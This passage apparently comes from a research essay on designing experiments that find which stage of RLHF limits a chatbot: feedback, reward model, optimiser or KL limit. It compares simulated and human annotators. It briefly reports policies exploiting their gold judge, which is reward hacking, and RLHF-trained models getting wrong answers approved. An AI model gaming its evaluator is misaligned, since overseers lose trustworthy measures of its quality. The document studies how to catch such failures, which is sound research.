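Losses are possible because a better fit to biased labels reproduces the bias more faithfully, and a better optimiser follows a wrong score further.

Switching to the gold reward is the most informative single replacement. If it barely helps PPO but greatly helps near-exact optimisation, PPO is failing to use a correct score. The laboratory should also record each reward's variance on the starting policy's answers, since PPO can learn slowly even from a perfect score if that score is nearly the same for all those answers. If the policy is still poor after the laboratory has replaced every stage, the cause is the starting model or the KL limit.

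### Why single replacements mislead

The following scores are invented. "Better feedback" could mean the gold reward, and "better optimiser" could mean near-exact optimisation.

| | Existing optimiser | Better optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Existing feedback | 50 | 48 |
| Better feedback | 58 | 66 |

A team that changed one thing at a time would find that better feedback adds 8 points and the better optimiser subtracts 2. It would expect a score of 56 from making both changes, when the actual score is 66, and would probably abandon the better optimiser.

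The optimiser's effect is $48-50=-2$ with the existing feedback and $66-58=+8$ with the better feedback. The effect of better feedback is $58-50=+8$ with the existing optimiser and $66-48=+18$ with the better one. Averaging gives each one's contribution:

$$\text{feedback} = \frac{8+18}{2} = 13, \qquad \text{optimiser} = \frac{-2+8}{2} = 3$$

These shares add up to the full gain of 16 points. Game theorists call this way of dividing credit the Shapley value. The two changes together gain 10 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the calculation assigns half of that to each. The equal split is a convention, and no developer would see the optimiser add exactly 3 points, so the laboratory should also publish all four scores.

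Four stages give 16 combinations. A stage's contribution is its average effect over the 24 orders in which the laboratory could replace the stages. Eight of the combinations use near-exact optimisation and need no policy training. Running the other eight combinations eight times each would mean training 64 policies. The laboratory could start with the two-by-two version, which requires training only 16, and divide the feedback into its three stages only if feedback turns out to matter.

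### Controls

The laboratory should try the same number of learning rates and KL coefficients for every combination, because the best KL coefficient in Ivison and colleagues' experiments depended on the reward model. It should choose settings on one set of prompts and report results on another, because the best of many runs often scores well partly by luck.

The laboratory should compare methods both at equal KL divergence and at each method's peak gold reward. Wolf and colleagues grouped measurements from all their repeats by KL divergence and compared gold rewards within each group. This shows how much a method gains for a given movement away from the reference policy, but it can penalise a method whose KL divergence comes partly from harmless changes of style. Comparing peaks avoids that problem but assumes perfect early stopping, which a real developer doesn't have. The laboratory can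 find each method's peak on half of the test prompts and measure the gold reward there on the other half.

Learning speed needs a separate measure from final performance, because an optimiser that reaches the same score in half the time would look no better on final performance alone. Muslimani and Taylor (2024) tested both final performance and the area under the learning curve in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*.

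The number of repeats needed depends on how much the results vary. If scores in the invented table had a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the difference between two averages of $n$ runs would have a standard error of $2\sqrt{2/n}$. With three runs of each kind, that is 1.6 points, so the optimiser's apparent loss of 2 points could easily be chance. Eight runs of each kind would bring the standard error down to 1 point. Muslimani and Taylor used five random seeds, and Wolf and colleagues used eight for all but one setting. Matching the runs can reduce the variation. Aouad and colleagues, for example, kept the starting model, the order of comparisons and the test answers the same when they compared clean labels with noisy ones.

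The laboratory also needs a second gold judge that plays no part in labelling, training or choosing when to stop. Liu and colleagues' policies learned to exploit their gold judge, and with only one judge such a policy would look like a success. If the second judge's scores fell while the first judge's kept rising, that would suggest the simulated population no longer resembles people. The second judge should come from a different family of models, though the two may still share some biases.

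The choice of baseline can hide a bad optimiser. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of tests, divides the policy's return by the return from the same kind of training on the true reward. This is a good measure of how much poor feedback lowers performance. But if a policy scores 45, training on the true reward scores 50 and the best attainable policy scores 100, the ratio is 0.9 even though the optimiser causes most of the shortfall. Dividing by the near-exact optimiser's return instead would reveal that shortfall.

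The laboratory should also report the gain per dollar. Suppose the better feedback in the invented table costs \$400,000 and the better optimiser \$50,000. If the laboratory buys the optimiser first, the chatbot gets worse. If it already has the better feedback, the optimiser adds 8 points for \$50,000, eight times as much per dollar as the feedback did. A developer should therefore buy both if it has \$450,000 and neither if it has only \$50,000. The bottleneck can also change as the dataset grows. In Aouad and colleagues' formula, it shifts from the number of comparisons to the KL budget, so the laboratory should repeat the two-by-two test with several dataset sizes and KL budgets.

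### How well simulated annotators stand in for people

This experiment depends on simulated annotators making the mistakes that people make. Lee and colleagues built simulated annotators that compare short clips of simulated robots moving, a setting where the true reward is known. They started with a perfect annotator and added one flaw at a time. One version flipped 10% of labels, another chose at random with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry model, and others skipped pairs in which both clips were poor or declared ties. A short-sighted version gave each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carried 65% of the weight.

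The two algorithms Lee and colleagues tested coped well with ties and skipped pairs, but often did badly with wrong labels. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes the effect of the 10% flips as dramatic. The walking tasks used at most 2,000 comparisons, which leaves less room for errors to average out than in the earlier arithmetic, where random errors only increased the number of labels needed. Lee and colleagues chose flaws that seemed plausible and did not measure how often people show them.

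For chatbots, *AlpacaFarm* (2023) reports that its LLM annotators agreed closely with people and shared their preference for longer answers and lists, but also had biases that people did not. The human check involved only 13 crowd workers. The best training settings differed between simulated and human feedback, so an optimiser tuned in simulation could do worse with human labels, and its measured contribution might not carry over.

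In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison of human and calculated labels. They trained a simulated figure to stand, walk or run, using either majority votes from 50 crowd workers on each pair of clips or labels calculated from the task's true reward. Each policy received 1,000 labels over ten rounds. A score of 1 means the policy did as well as one trained directly on the true reward.

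| Period | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round, same clips | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| After one round, same clips | Simulated | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| All training up to the last round | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| All training up to the last round | Simulated | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round | Simulated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

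The simulated labels predicted the results with human labels well until the last round, then overestimated them, especially for standing. An experiment that relied on simulated labels could underestimate how much feedback limits the finished policy.

Human labels worked better than simulated ones in the first round, although the two matched on only 58% to 75% of pairs. Metcalf and colleagues think this is because people declared ties between clips that were equally bad, whereas the simulated annotator always picked a winner. Lee and colleagues had also found ties more useful than forced choices on a hard walking task. Agreement between annotators did not reliably predict which labels were useful. Policies trained on the 100 pairs with the most agreement scored 0.55 for standing and 0.56 for walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for policies trained on randomly chosen pairs, though they did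 slightly better at running.

Some of the later gap may have causes other than human error. The policy that people trained to walk had learned to run, and the crowd may have counted running as walking when the task's reward function did not. Each policy also produced its own clips after the first round, so the two groups of annotators were no longer judging the same behaviour.

Simulations also leave out much of what affects people as they give feedback. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, list fatigue, distraction, misunderstood instructions and settling for a quick answer that seems good enough. They knew of no study that had measured fatigue or response bias in RLHF, so a laboratory has no established rates to simulate. It would have to try a range of values for $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ and report whether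 the bottleneck changes within that range.

### A version with human annotators

To test real labels, the laboratory could have the same 20,000 pairs of answers labelled three times. The ordinary labels come from annotators working under the usual time limit. The careful labels come from people with relevant expertise, who have much more time and can search the web and run code. The repeat labels come from new annotators working under the ordinary conditions, to show how much the results vary when only the people change. To find out whether time, tools or expertise matters most, the laboratory can vary each separately on a few hundred pairs and count how many labels change, without training any models.

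Annotators should not see earlier labels. They should all get the same description of the model, because *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that people's beliefs about what an agent can do affect which behaviour they prefer, and that simple interventions can change those beliefs. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that tiredness can lower the quality of later labels, so each annotator should see the pairs in a different random order.

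The laboratory then trains a reward model on each set of labels and a policy on each reward model, using the same starting models, prompts, optimiser and settings. It should also do a second set of runs in which it retunes the settings equally for each reward model. It can use best-of-N with the same reward models as a second optimiser, which completes a human-feedback version of the two-by-two table without training more policies.

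Experts who supplied no training labels should judge the results on new prompts, without knowing which policy wrote which answer. They need the same time and tools as the careful annotators, or they may reward the mistakes that the careful labels removed. If the policy trained on careful labels has a true win rate of 53%, the laboratory needs about 2,200 independent judgements for an 80% chance of detecting the advantage. It also needs several training runs for each set of labels, because even thousands of judgements of a single policy can't show whether another run would give the same result.

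Testing the reward models on careful labels held back from training helps to explain the outcome.

| Reward model's accuracy on careful labels | Experts' verdict on the policy | Most likely limit |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Improves | The ordinary labels |
| Improves | Unchanged | The optimiser, the KL limit or the scores of new answers |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The reward model or the number of pairs |

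Another possible explanation for the last row is that careful annotators mostly agreed with the ordinary ones. The laboratory can check this by counting how many labels changed.

Using only a fixed set of answers is a serious limitation, because annotators may make more errors on the trained policies' answers than on the original 20,000 pairs. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that people approved more wrong answers after RLHF than before it. After training, ordinary and careful annotators should both label a sample of each new policy's answers. If they disagree more often than they did on the original pairs, the first round of relabelling underestimated the errors in the feedback.

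Careful labels also cost more. If each costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, a developer could buy 200,000 ordinary labels for the price of 20,000 careful ones. Comparing these two options would show which produces the better policy, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of label quality, because the larger set requires new answers.

### The choice of target

Neither version of the experiment can settle whose preferences the chatbot should follow, or how to weigh them. In the simulation, the laboratory chooses the answer when it defines $u$, before the first run. In the earlier example, 60% of people mildly preferred A and 40% strongly preferred B. A policy that always gives A falls 2.2 units short if the target is average utility, entirely because of aggregation, but has no shortfall if the target is the majority's choice.

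With human annotators, the experimenter makes the choice by writing the instructions and selecting the experts. Doctors might judge a reply to a worried patient mainly on accuracy, while patients might care more about whether it was kind. More time and better tools would not necessarily make them agree.

The laboratory can still calculate its results for several targets, such as average utility, the majority's choice and the utility of the worst-off group. If the same stage is the bottleneck for every target, a developer can fix that stage without choosing among the targets. Otherwise, the developer has to choose a target first.
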